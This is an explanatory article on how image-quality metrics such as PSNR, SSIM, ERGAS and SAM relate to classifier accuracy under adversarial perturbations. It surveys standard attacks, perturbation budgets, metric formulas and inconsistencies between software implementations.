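# Image-quality metrics (PSNR, SSIM, ERGAS, SAM) and classification accuracy under adversarial perturbation

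## What are adversarial perturbations, and why are they described with image-quality scores?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "robin" or "washing machine". An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, usually very small, that an attacker computes to make the classifier give the wrong answer. Papers on such attacks often report measures borrowed from image processing, commonly the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Two others, ERGAS and the spectral angle mapper (SAM), come from satellite imaging. Each measures how close the changed picture is to the original. The question is whether these scores also indicate how far the classifier's accuracy will fall.

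### Perturbations and accuracy

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats a classifier as a function that turns pixel values into a score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. An attack adds a perturbation δ to the image x and succeeds if a wrong class scores highest for x + δ. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, in which the neural network VGG-19 labels a photograph as a robin with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel value by at most 4, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, changes the label, although a person sees no difference. This attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose beforehand.

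Papers use the word "adversarial" differently. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reserves "adversarial perturbation" for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls every image that an attack produces adversarial, even if the classifier labels it correctly. Measuring how often attacks work requires the wider usage, because failed attacks must be counted too.

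Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the same share after the attacker has perturbed the images. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels. The last two add up to 100% in some papers but not in others, because studies differ in which images they count.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right. An attacker perturbs all 100, and the classifier now gets 45 of those 90 wrong, while the ten it already had wrong stay wrong. Accuracy under attack is 45%. The attack's success rate is 50% if only the 90 images the classifier had right are counted (45 of 90), and 55% if all the images are counted (55 of 100).

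Papers differ on whether they count images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Kurakin and colleagues computed accuracy on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gave accuracy on the clean images as the baseline. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, excluded images that their classifier had misclassified before the attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) defines success for untargeted attacks as a predicted label that differs from the true one, so an image misclassified before the attack already meets the definition. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that definitions of success vary and that some require only that the label change. In the scheme set out in *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison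 of black-box attacks, success may also require that the attack stay within limits on the number of queries to the classifier and the size of the change.

The choice of which images to count does little harm within a single study, but it matters when someone pools success rates from several classifiers. If the success rate includes every misclassified image, a classifier with 60% clean accuracy shows a "success rate" of 40% even when the attack does nothing.

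Accuracy under attack also depends on how strong the attack is, since a weak attack leaves accuracy higher than a stronger one would. To address this, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test suite that runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

### Budgets and norms

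An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a robin with a picture of a truck. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, and allow only images whose distance from the original is at most ε. A reported accuracy under attack means little unless ε is also reported. Carlini and colleagues give an extreme example in which every pixel can change by half of its full range. The attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

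The distance is usually one of four L-norms. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the square root. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Here are two perturbations of an image with only four grey pixels:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
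| +3, 0, −4, 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| +2, −2, +2, −2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The two-pixel change is smaller than the four-pixel change under L0 and L1, but larger under L2 and L∞. An L∞ budget of 2 allows only the four-pixel change, while an L0 budget of two pixels allows only the two-pixel change. Describing a perturbation as "small" is therefore incomplete without naming the norm.

The L∞ norm is a common choice for images. A frequent budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is roughly 0.03.

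### The attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient, which is how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be the scores for every class or only the label. Some black-box attackers build a substitute classifier, attack it, and hope that the same perturbed images also fool the original.

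Attacks also differ in what they search for. One family takes the budget as given and pushes the classifier's loss, the measure of error used in training, as high as it will go within that budget:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss.
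- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that step in small increments and after each one pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from the original.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it, does nearly the same from random starting points inside the budget.

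The other family looks for the smallest change that works:

- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, changes the most influential pixels a few at a time until the target class wins or the attack reaches a cap on altered pixels.
- DeepFool treats the classifier as if it were linear near the image, steps to the closest boundary with another class, and repeats until the label flips.
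- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the classifier gives the target label.
- The Boundary attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the original, staying just on the wrong side of the boundary.
- HopSkipJump also travels along the boundary, and estimates from the returned labels which way to go.

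The last two need only labels, which makes them black-box attacks; the other six use gradients.

When an attack has a fixed budget, which limits the size of the change, studies report how often it succeeds. A search for the smallest change almost always succeeds, so studies report the size instead. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), for example, gives the classifier's remaining accuracy for its L∞ attacks and the median perturbation size for the rest. One kind of result can be turned into the other. If the smallest successful changes for five images have sizes 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9, a budget of 3 breaks three of the five, which leaves 40% accuracy under attack. Sweeping the budget from zero upwards gives the curve of accuracy against ε, which Carlini and colleagues recommend including in evaluations.

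The division can also mislead anyone looking for a link between image quality and attack success. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, ran twelve attacks on small colour photographs. The five smallest-change attacks listed above succeeded 96% to 99% of the time, while FGSM, which they ran with small budgets, succeeded 70% of the time. When nearly every attempt succeeds, success varies too little for any score to predict it well.

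### Two uses of a quality score

PSNR, SSIM, ERGAS and SAM are full-reference metrics, meaning they need the original image for comparison. Engineers devised such metrics to judge how compression, transmission or processing affects an image. Attack researchers adopted them partly because the L-norms only crudely approximate what people see. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance they use matches human perception perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues leave better notions of similarity to future research.

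Attack papers mostly use the scores to show that a change is hard to see. Guo and colleagues list PSNR and SSIM under "imperceptibility", separately from success rate, and add that computed scores do not always agree with human viewers. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) reports success rate, SSIM and PSNR in separate table columns. An attack does well there if it combines a high success rate with high SSIM and PSNR.

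Some papers also treat the score as a sign of how much harm the perturbation does. *Latent Magic* (2023) argues that reporting SSIM or PSNR alone is not enough, because attacks that are allowed more distortion often have higher success rates. It also warns that the normal range of the scores varies between datasets. Puccetti and colleagues (2024) tested whether the scores indicate harm by training a model to predict an attack's success from L-norms and quality metrics, including ERGAS and SAM.

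The claims about visibility and harm need separate evidence. Visibility depends on the two images and the person looking at them, while harm depends on the classifier, and a full-reference metric is computed without the classifier. The claim about harm is the main question here. It is somewhat plausible at first, because a larger perturbation budget never hurts an attacker who uses it well, and larger changes generally produce worse scores.

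The ImageNet experiment of Kurakin and colleagues shows that image quality and classification accuracy can be only loosely connected. They attacked one network, Inception v3, with budgets from 2 to 128 steps per pixel. FGSM cut accuracy by about half at the smallest budgets. Accuracy stayed near that level up to a budget of 32 and fell to almost nothing only towards 128. Because FGSM changes practically every pixel by the full budget, the typical pixel error grew sixteenfold between budgets of 2 and 32. That lowers PSNR by about 24 decibels, a very large drop, but accuracy changed little. The iterative attacks misled the network more often than FGSM did and damaged the picture less.

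Most of the evidence on the main question consists of correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to their ranks, so it is 1 if one quantity always rises as the other rises and −1 if it always falls. If accuracy is 90%, 88%, 85% and 10% at budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the Spearman correlation between budget and accuracy is −1 and the Pearson correlation is about −0.81.

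A low Pearson value therefore does not rule out a nonlinear relation. In 2023, Puccetti and colleagues studied the related problem of whether a detector would flag an attacked image. They found no notable Pearson correlations between single metrics and the detectors' answers. But a random forest, a learning method that can capture nonlinear patterns, predicted one detector's answers with 84% accuracy from the L1 norm alone, compared with 70% from L0.

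Higher PSNR and SSIM mean that the perturbed image matches the original more closely, whereas higher ERGAS and SAM mean that it matches less closely. If larger changes lower accuracy, PSNR and SSIM should correlate positively with accuracy under attack, and ERGAS and SAM negatively. Using attack success rate instead of accuracy reverses all four signs.

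## How do PSNR, SSIM, ERGAS and SAM work, and what does each miss?

The four metrics differ mainly in what they compare the error with. PSNR compares it with a constant, SSIM with the local brightness and contrast, and ERGAS with the average brightness of each colour band. SAM does not depend on brightness and measures only differences in the mix of colours. The example for all four is a perturbation that raises or lowers every pixel value by 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and keeps every value within that range. This is the largest change that the common budget of 8/255 allows.

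### PSNR

PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE): subtract one image from the other, square every difference, and take the average. It then expresses the error relative to the largest possible pixel value, on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255) − 10 · log₁₀(MSE)

In the example every squared difference is 64, so the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 48.1 − 18.1 = 30.1 decibels (dB). PSNR depends only on the pixel differences, so a portrait and a blank wall with these differences both score 30.1 dB. Halving all the differences adds 6 dB. Identical images have an infinite PSNR, and the lowest possible value is 0 dB, which occurs when every pixel flips between black and white.

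In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) called MSE the simplest and most widely used full-reference metric, and treated PSNR as closely related. Both are easy to calculate and convenient in optimisation, but Wang and colleagues argued that they match perceived quality poorly.

PSNR contains the same information as the L2 norm. If an image has n pixel values, the square of L2 is n times the MSE, which gives

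PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255) + 10 · log₁₀(n) − 20 · log₁₀(L2)

For images of the same size, L2 is the only variable on the right, so a larger L2 always means a lower PSNR. A paper that lists both for each image is therefore listing the same measurement twice. The second gives a random forest no new information, because the forest only splits values at thresholds.

PSNR and L2 can disagree when images differ in size or when scores are averaged. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ±8 perturbation has an L2 of 1.74. The same L2 spread over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a PSNR of 47 dB instead of 30. For averaging, suppose attack A makes a change of L2 size 4 on each of two images, while attack B makes changes of size 1 and 8. Attack B has the larger average L2 (4.5 against 4), but its average PSNR is 3 dB better, because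 PSNR is logarithmic and the very small change raises the average a lot. If an attack leaves even one image untouched, the average PSNR is infinite unless the researchers drop that image or cap its score.

PSNR also has a floor under an L∞ budget. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the MSE cannot exceed ε², so PSNR cannot fall below 20 · log₁₀(255/ε). The floor is 30.1 dB for a budget of 8, 36.1 dB for 4 and 42.1 dB for 2. FGSM lands close to the floor, so its PSNR adds little information beyond ε. A reported PSNR well below the floor indicates a mistake, perhaps in the scale of the pixel values.

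PSNR does not measure where the errors are or what pattern they form. Turning a single pixel of a 32 × 32 image from black to white gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB, the same as changing every pixel by 8.

### SSIM

Wang and colleagues designed SSIM to capture some of that pattern. They reasoned that human vision is good at extracting the structure of a scene, so a metric should measure how much structure a distortion destroys. For example, a dimmer lamp changes every pixel in a photograph of a room but leaves the furniture recognisable. SSIM therefore compares small patches of the two images separately on brightness, contrast and structure, where structure is the pattern that remains once brightness and contrast have been evened out.

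Call the original patch x and the changed patch y. Their mean brightnesses are μx and μy, their standard deviations (a measure of contrast) are σx and σy, and their covariance, which measures how far they go up and down together, is σxy. The three comparisons are

- brightness: (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)
- contrast: (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)
- structure: (σxy + C₂/2) / (σxσy + C₂/2)

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by almost nothing in dark or flat patches. The usual settings are C₁ = (0.01 · 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 · 255)² ≈ 58.5. Multiplying the three comparisons and simplifying gives the usual formula:

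SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂) / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The patch is an 11 × 11 pixel window that slides across the image, with pixels near its centre counting for more. The image's score is the average over all window positions, and identical images score 1. Scores can be negative where the changed patch reverses the light and dark of the original. MSU VQMT's *SSIM (Structural Similarity)*, the documentation of a video-quality tool, gives the range as −1 to 1.

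The score for the ±8 perturbation now depends on the picture. Suppose that within a patch the ups and downs cancel out and have no correlation with the patch's own pattern. The brightness term is then 1, and the rest works out as follows:

| Patch and change | PSNR | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong texture (σx = 50), ±8 noise | 30.1 dB | 0.99 |
| Weak texture (σx = 5), ±8 noise | 30.1 dB | 0.63 |
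| Flat (σx = 0), ±8 noise | 30.1 dB | 0.48 |
| Any texture, mean brightness 120, +8 everywhere | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |

So the same attack with the same budget gets a higher SSIM on a picture of gravel than on a picture of clear sky. This matches human vision to some extent, since texture hides noise, but it also makes an attack's average SSIM depend on how much texture the dataset contains. The last row shows that SSIM barely changes when every value is raised by 8, which brightens the image without altering its pattern.

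How closely are PSNR and SSIM related? A little algebra on the formula above shows that they use the same ingredients. Write V for the variance of the difference between the patches. Then

SSIM = [1 − (μx − μy)² / (μx² + μy² + C₁)] · [1 − V / (σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The mean squared error of the patch is exactly (μx − μy)² + V. SSIM thus splits the squared error into a brightness part and a pattern part, and measures the first relative to the patches' brightness and the second relative to their contrast. Adding stronger uncorrelated noise to a given image worsens both PSNR and SSIM. The two scores can disagree when we compare different images or different kinds of change.

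PSNR and SSIM can disagree widely. Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, tuning each so that the MSE was 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). SSIM was 0.99 for a shift in brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for JPEG compression. These scores matched how the pictures looked much better than the identical MSE values did.

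A second demonstration in the same paper resembles an adversarial attack on the metric. Wang and colleagues added noise with an MSE of 2,500 (a PSNR of 14.2 dB) to a crop of the boat picture, then followed the gradient of SSIM up and down while holding the MSE fixed. The noisy image had an SSIM of 0.30, and the search found one image at 0.93 and another at −0.54. At least at such heavy distortion, PSNR alone barely constrains SSIM.

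PSNR and SSIM can also rank images in opposite orders under ordinary compression. Wang and colleagues compressed photographs with JPEG2000, including one of some caps, which had a PSNR of 34.6 dB and an SSIM of 0.94, and one of some bikes, which had a PSNR of 33.5 dB and an SSIM of 0.97. They thought the bikes looked better.

The numbers in the table above are for noise that is uncorrelated with the image. An adversarial perturbation may be correlated with it, because the attacker computes the perturbation from the classifier's response to that image. Consider a weakly textured patch in which half the pixels lie 5 above the mean and half lie 5 below. A ±8 change that raises the light pixels and lowers the dark ones exaggerates the pattern and gives an SSIM of 0.75. Reversing the signs of the change inverts the pattern and gives an SSIM of 0.31. Uncorrelated noise gave 0.63. The perturbation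 budget and the PSNR are the same in all three cases.

In a flat patch with zero-mean noise, SSIM reduces to C₂ / (V + C₂), so the score depends heavily on the constant C₂. For the ±8 perturbation, replacing the factor 0.03 in C₂ with 0.01 lowers SSIM from 0.48 to 0.09, and replacing it with 0.05 raises it to 0.72. Wang and colleagues called their values for the constants "somewhat arbitrary" and found that changing them made little difference, but their experiments used compressed photographs. Datasets with large plain backgrounds, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, contain many flat patches.

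The 2004 paper tested how well SSIM measures quality on 344 images, made by compressing 29 colour photographs with JPEG or JPEG2000. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each image. SSIM predicted the mean opinion scores better than PSNR and two other metrics on every criterion in the test. The calculation used only the brightness of the images, after shrinking them by half. Wang and colleagues found that adding colour made little difference on these images but warned against assuming the same for colour images in general. The test was fair for compression, but it included no adversarial perturbations or classifiers.

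### ERGAS

ERGAS was developed to measure the quality of merged satellite images. Many satellites take a sharp black-and-white image and a coarser image in several colour bands, which software merges into one sharp colour image. Wald, Ranchin and Mangolini (1997), in *Fusion of Satellite Images of Different Spatial Resolutions*, proposed five sets of criteria for judging whether merging preserves the colours. *Quality of high resolution synthesised images* (2000) then proposed a single, simple measure, now known as ERGAS, short for the French for "relative dimensionless global error in synthesis". Based on published results, it classed values below 3 as good quality.

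Take each colour band k separately, compute the square root of its MSE (the RMSE), and divide by the mean brightness μₖ of that band in the original. ERGAS combines these relative errors over the N bands:

ERGAS = 100 · ratio · √[ (1/N) · Σ (RMSEₖ / μₖ)² ]

The ratio in ERGAS accounts for the difference in resolution between the satellite images being merged. An adversarial image has the same resolution as its original, so the natural choice is 1. ERGAS is 0 for identical images and has no upper limit.

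In the example, the RMSE is 8 in every band. If every band has a mean brightness of 120, ERGAS is 100 · 8/120 = 6.7. If the mean is 20, ERGAS is 40, so the same perturbation gets a score six times worse on the darker image.

Dividing by brightness makes sense for a satellite sensor, where bands can have very different signal levels and an error matters in proportion to the signal. When comparing attacks, however, it makes the score depend on the photograph's brightness, which has no obvious connection to how easily the classifier makes a mistake. The score also becomes useless if someone computes it after subtracting the dataset's mean from every pixel, a common preprocessing step, because the band means are then close to zero and dividing by them makes the score extremely large.

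For a grey image, or a colour image whose bands have the same mean, ERGAS is the RMSE times a constant, so it ranks attacks on that image exactly as PSNR and L2 do. It adds information only when the band means differ. Suppose an image has mean values of 150 in red, 100 in green and 20 in blue. Changing only the red values by ±8 gives an ERGAS of 3.1, while changing only the blue values by ±8 gives 23, although the PSNR is 34.8 dB in both cases.

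Like PSNR, ERGAS averages over the whole image, so it does not show where within a band the errors lie. Unlike the other three metrics, its score can change if the original and changed images are swapped, because the formula includes the brightness of the original but not that of the changed image.

### SAM

The spectral angle mapper also comes from remote sensing. Its usual citation is a 1992 workshop paper by Yuhas, Goetz and Boardman, *Discrimination among semi-arid landscape endmembers using the Spectral Angle Mapper (SAM) algorithm*. The paper used data collected by aircraft in three seasons over dunes on the High Plains east of Greeley, Colorado. "Endmembers" are the pure materials, such as bare soil or a kind of plant, that mix to make up a landscape.

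SAM was originally a way to label pixels. A spectral imager records many wavelengths per pixel, and the list of values can be treated as an arrow in a space with one axis per wavelength. According to documentation from NV5 Geospatial, which sells image-analysis software, SAM measures the angle between each pixel's arrow and the arrow of a known material. It treats small angles as close matches and leaves the pixel unlabelled if the angle exceeds a threshold. The angle is useful because it doesn't depend on the arrow's length. Soil in shadow reflects less light than soil in the sun, but if the light drops by the same proportion at every wavelength, the arrow gets shorter and keeps its direction.

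As a quality metric, SAM compares each pixel of the original with the same pixel of the changed image and averages the angles:

SAM = arccos[ (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) ]

Here a and b are the two arrows, a · b is their dot product and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The angle is 0 if the colours keep their proportions. Pixel values are never negative, so the angle cannot exceed 90 degrees (1.57 radians).

An ordinary photograph has only three bands. Here are three changes to the grey pixel (100, 100, 100), each with a largest change of 8:

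| Changed pixel | PSNR | SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (108, 108, 108) | 30.1 dB | 0° |
| (108, 108, 92) | 30.1 dB | 4.2° |
| (108, 100, 92) | 31.8 dB | 3.7° |

Changing the pixel to (108, 108, 108) makes it a lighter grey, which SAM scores as no change. Changing it to (108, 100, 92) gives it a slight orange tint. The tinted pixel is closer to the original by PSNR, because one of its three values stayed the same, but the lighter grey is closer by SAM.

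Because SAM does not measure brightness, classification accuracy can fall even when SAM is 0. An attacker could darken some pixels and lighten others in whatever pattern misleads the classifier, as long as each pixel kept its colour proportions. Attacks normally change those proportions too, but SAM still barely reflects the part of every perturbation that points along the original colour.

Dark pixels count for more in SAM, much as they do in ERGAS, because the angle is roughly the sideways part of the change divided by the length of the arrow. Applying +8, 0 and −8 to the grey pixel (20, 20, 20) turns the arrow by 18 degrees, compared with 3.7 degrees for (100, 100, 100). A completely black pixel has an arrow of zero length, so the angle is undefined.

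### Why published values are hard to compare

The definitions above leave several choices open, and the software that researchers use makes different ones.

The scale of the pixels matters most. PSNR is calculated from the largest possible pixel value, which is 255 for whole-number pixels and 1 for pixels rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a program assumes 255 and receives pixels between 0 and 1, the ±8 perturbation scores 78 dB instead of 30. SSIM's constants also depend on this maximum. If they are set for 0 to 255 and the pixels are between 0 and 1, they are much larger than the other terms, and the SSIM of the ±8 perturbation rounds to 1.000 on any patch. Using constants meant for 0 to 1 on pixels from 0 to 255 lowers the SSIM of the weakly textured patch from 0.63 to 0.44 and that of the flat patch from 0.48 to practically 0. The Python libraries Kornia and PIQ both assume a maximum of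 1 by default, according to Kornia's *Image quality* and PIQ's *Functional Interface* documentation pages.

PSNR also depends on how colour is handled. PIQ can compute it over all three colour channels or over brightness alone. For a change from (100, 100, 100) to (108, 100, 92), the PSNR over the three channels is 31.8 dB. Standard brightness weights are about 0.30 for red, 0.59 for green and 0.11 for blue, so the red and blue changes partly cancel. Brightness rises by only 1.5, and the PSNR over brightness is 44.7 dB.

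SSIM also depends more on how the program handles edges when images are small. Near an edge, the 11-pixel window extends past the image, so the program must either skip those positions or fill in the missing pixels. Kornia fills them in by default, while the original MATLAB code, according to Kornia's documentation, keeps only the positions where the window fits. On a 224 × 224 photograph the window fits at 91% of positions, so the choice makes little difference. It fits at only 47% on a 32 × 32 image and 41% on a 28 × 28 MNIST digit. Much of the research on adversarial perturbations uses images of these sizes.

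ERGAS has the largest discrepancies, because papers and libraries give different formulas for it. Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, put the resolution ratio inside the square root and sum over the bands instead of averaging. In both of their papers, Puccetti and colleagues replace the resolution ratio in the formula with the image's height divided by its width. This is harmless for the square images they used, but rotating a rectangular image by 90 degrees would change its score.

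TorchMetrics' *Error Relative Global Dim. Synthesis (ERGAS)* gives a formula that divides by the ratio, which defaults to 4. This default suits satellite images whose colour pixels are four times as wide as the black-and-white ones. An older version seems to have multiplied by the ratio instead. An example in TorchMetrics' documentation page *error relative global dimensionless synthesis* compares random values between 0 and 1 with the same values times 0.75. ERGAS without any ratio should be about 38.5 here, so dividing by 4 would give about 10, but the page lists 154, which matches multiplying by 4. The *ERGAS* function in the image-reconstruction library deepinv requires the user to state the ratio rather than assuming a default.

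For the ±8 perturbation on a colour image with a mean of 120 in each band, the variants give:

| Formula | ERGAS |
| --- | --- |
| Ratio 1, average over bands | 6.7 |
| Podder and Ghosh, ratio 1 | 11.5 |
| Puccetti and colleagues, photograph 640 wide and 480 high | 5.0 |
| The same photograph turned on its side | 8.9 |
| TorchMetrics, default ratio | 1.7 |
| TorchMetrics, older version, default ratio | 26.7 |

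Only one of these values falls below 3, the threshold for a good satellite image, and it does so because of a default setting.

Sewar, another Python library, matters most here because both research groups that applied ERGAS and SAM to adversarial images used it. PyPI's *Sewar* page lists the metrics and the expected input, an array of height by width by colour channels, but not the ERGAS settings. Puccetti and colleagues' results give some clues to those settings. They used Sewar for their 2023 paper, and the 2024 paper has the same set of quality metrics.

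The 2024 paper lists an FGSM image with an L2 of 1.66 and an ERGAS of 2,648. The image is 32 × 32 in colour, so its RMSE is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a mean brightness of 0.5, the paper's formula gives an ERGAS of about 6, roughly 440 times smaller than the reported value. Part of the gap also appears between ERGAS and RASE, a closely related metric that divides the error by the mean brightness of all bands together. With a ratio of 1, equally bright bands and the usual factor of 100 in both metrics, the two should be equal. In the rows for FGSM, PGD, JSMA and HopSkipJump, ERGAS is between 6.93 and 6.99 times RASE. Multiplying by a ratio of 4 and summing three bands instead of averaging them would produce a factor of 4 · √3, or 6.93.

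That leaves a factor of about 64 in both metrics. The program would produce this factor if it worked in windows of 8 × 8 pixels and divided the mean brightness by the number of pixels one time too many. This part is less certain because it depends on the assumed brightness of 0.5. It also does not fit the results of Podder and Ghosh, who used Sewar too. Their FGSM images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, have a PSNR of 18.6 dB and an ERGAS of 88, but the same multiplier would give an ERGAS of about 10,000. The two groups may have used different versions of Sewar or arranged their images differently in the array.

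SAM's per-pixel angle is meaningless on a one-band image such as an MNIST digit. With a single axis, all arrows point the same way, so the angle is undefined for black pixels and 0 for all others. Yet Podder and Ghosh report a SAM of 0.28 for FGSM on MNIST, so some other calculation must have produced it. The calculation may have treated all the pixels of a band as a single long arrow, with one axis per pixel. Alternatively, the program may have misread the array format. A stack of grey images has three dimensions, just like one colour image, so a program that expects height, width and colour could read the columns of the digits as colours.

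An angle between whole bands is a valid measure, but it has little in common with the per-pixel angle. If ±8 noise, identical in all three colour channels, is added to a uniform grey image with the value 100, every pixel stays grey and the per-pixel SAM is 0. Treating each band as one long vector instead gives an angle of 4.6 degrees, which behaves much like a relative L2 distance. Units also vary between implementations. The small Python library cilissa returns degrees by default, while other programs use radians, so 3.7 in one paper and 0.065 in another can be the same result.

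Several of the SSIM values in Podder and Ghosh are pairs, such as (0.882, 0.945) for FGSM on MNIST. The program most likely returned the full SSIM first, then the product of the contrast and structure terms. That product leaves out the brightness term, which never exceeds 1, so it should usually be further from zero than the full SSIM. The second number is further from zero in nearly all the pairs, including a negative one, (−0.13, −0.24), for DeepFool.

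Some of these discrepancies don't affect correlations. A constant multiplier cancels out of both the Pearson and the Spearman coefficient, so an ERGAS that is 440 times too large correlates with accuracy exactly as strongly as the correct one. The multiplier does matter when comparing values between papers or applying the threshold of 3. But switching from per-pixel to whole-band angles, or from brightness over the whole image to brightness in small windows, changes the order of the images. Two studies can then report correlations for "SAM" or "ERGAS" while measuring different things.

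## Why can a change that scores as tiny alter the prediction?

A full-reference metric such as PSNR depends only on the two images being compared, while a classifier's prediction depends on the single image it receives and on its own weights. The same perturbed image can therefore fool one classifier but not another, even though its PSNR relative to the original is the same in both cases.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations of MNIST digits against an ordinarily trained network, which mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images. A second network, which they had trained partly on FGSM images, mislabelled only 19.6% of the same images. Any score computed by comparing the original and perturbed images would be identical for both networks.

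### How small changes add up

The simplest classifier already explains much of this. A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b:

s = w · x + b

A linear classifier chooses one class if its score s is positive and the other if s is negative. Attackers fooled such classifiers long before the current interest in neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the research to 2004, when researchers edited emails to get them past linear spam filters.

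A perturbation δ shifts s by w · δ. Suppose the budget lets each pixel value change by at most ε. To lower s as far as possible, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. All the products then have the same sign, and the size of the shift is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

where d is the number of pixel values and ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. This is the FGSM perturbation, and for a linear classifier no other perturbation within the budget does more harm.

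Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. The products have random signs and mostly cancel. The shift is zero on average, and its typical size (its standard deviation) is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of the weights.

Both perturbations change every pixel value by exactly ε, so both have a mean squared error of ε² and the same PSNR. The ratio of their effects, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, depends only on the weights. It is 1 if a single pixel value has all the weight and √d if all the weights are equally large. For weights that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the average size of a weight is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation, and the ratio comes to about √(2d/π):

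| Images | Pixel values (d) | Effect of the aligned perturbation relative to random noise | Equivalent difference in PSNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 22 times | 27 dB |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 44 times | 33 dB |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 310 times | 50 dB |

The last column shows how much lower the PSNR must be for random noise to shift s as much as the aligned perturbation does.

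Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has s = 1 and the budget is 8 steps per pixel value, which gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB. If random noise typically shifts s by 0.05, it has practically no chance of changing the label. The aligned perturbation shifts s by 2.2, to −1.2, which changes the label. At half the budget, it still shifts s by 1.1, just enough to change the label, and the PSNR rises to 36.1 dB. The image with the changed label therefore gets a better quality score than the noisy image, which almost certainly keeps its label.

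A change that scores as tiny can alter the prediction because PSNR averages the squared changes over all pixels, while the classifier adds up their effects. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the average size of a weight stays the same, the largest possible shift in the classifier's output grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. PSNR stays at 30.1 dB whatever the image size.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests this on a linear classifier, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean digits. When FGSM could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose to 99%. The perturbation was the pattern of plus and minus signs among the model's weights, which a person would not readily connect with 3s or 7s.

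PSNR does limit the shift, which can never exceed ‖w‖₂ times the L2 size of the perturbation, and that size follows from the PSNR and the image size. A high enough PSNR therefore guarantees that the label stays the same. But the PSNR required depends on ‖w‖₂ and s, and nobody can calculate either from the images alone.

### Reversing the sign

Subtracting a perturbation δ from an image instead of adding it reverses the perturbation's direction but keeps its size. The squared differences stay the same, and so do PSNR, the L-norms and ERGAS. For small perturbations, however, the classifier's loss J changes by about ∇J · δ when δ is added and by about −∇J · δ when it is subtracted, so if adding δ pushes the classifier towards an error, subtracting it pushes the classifier towards the right answer.

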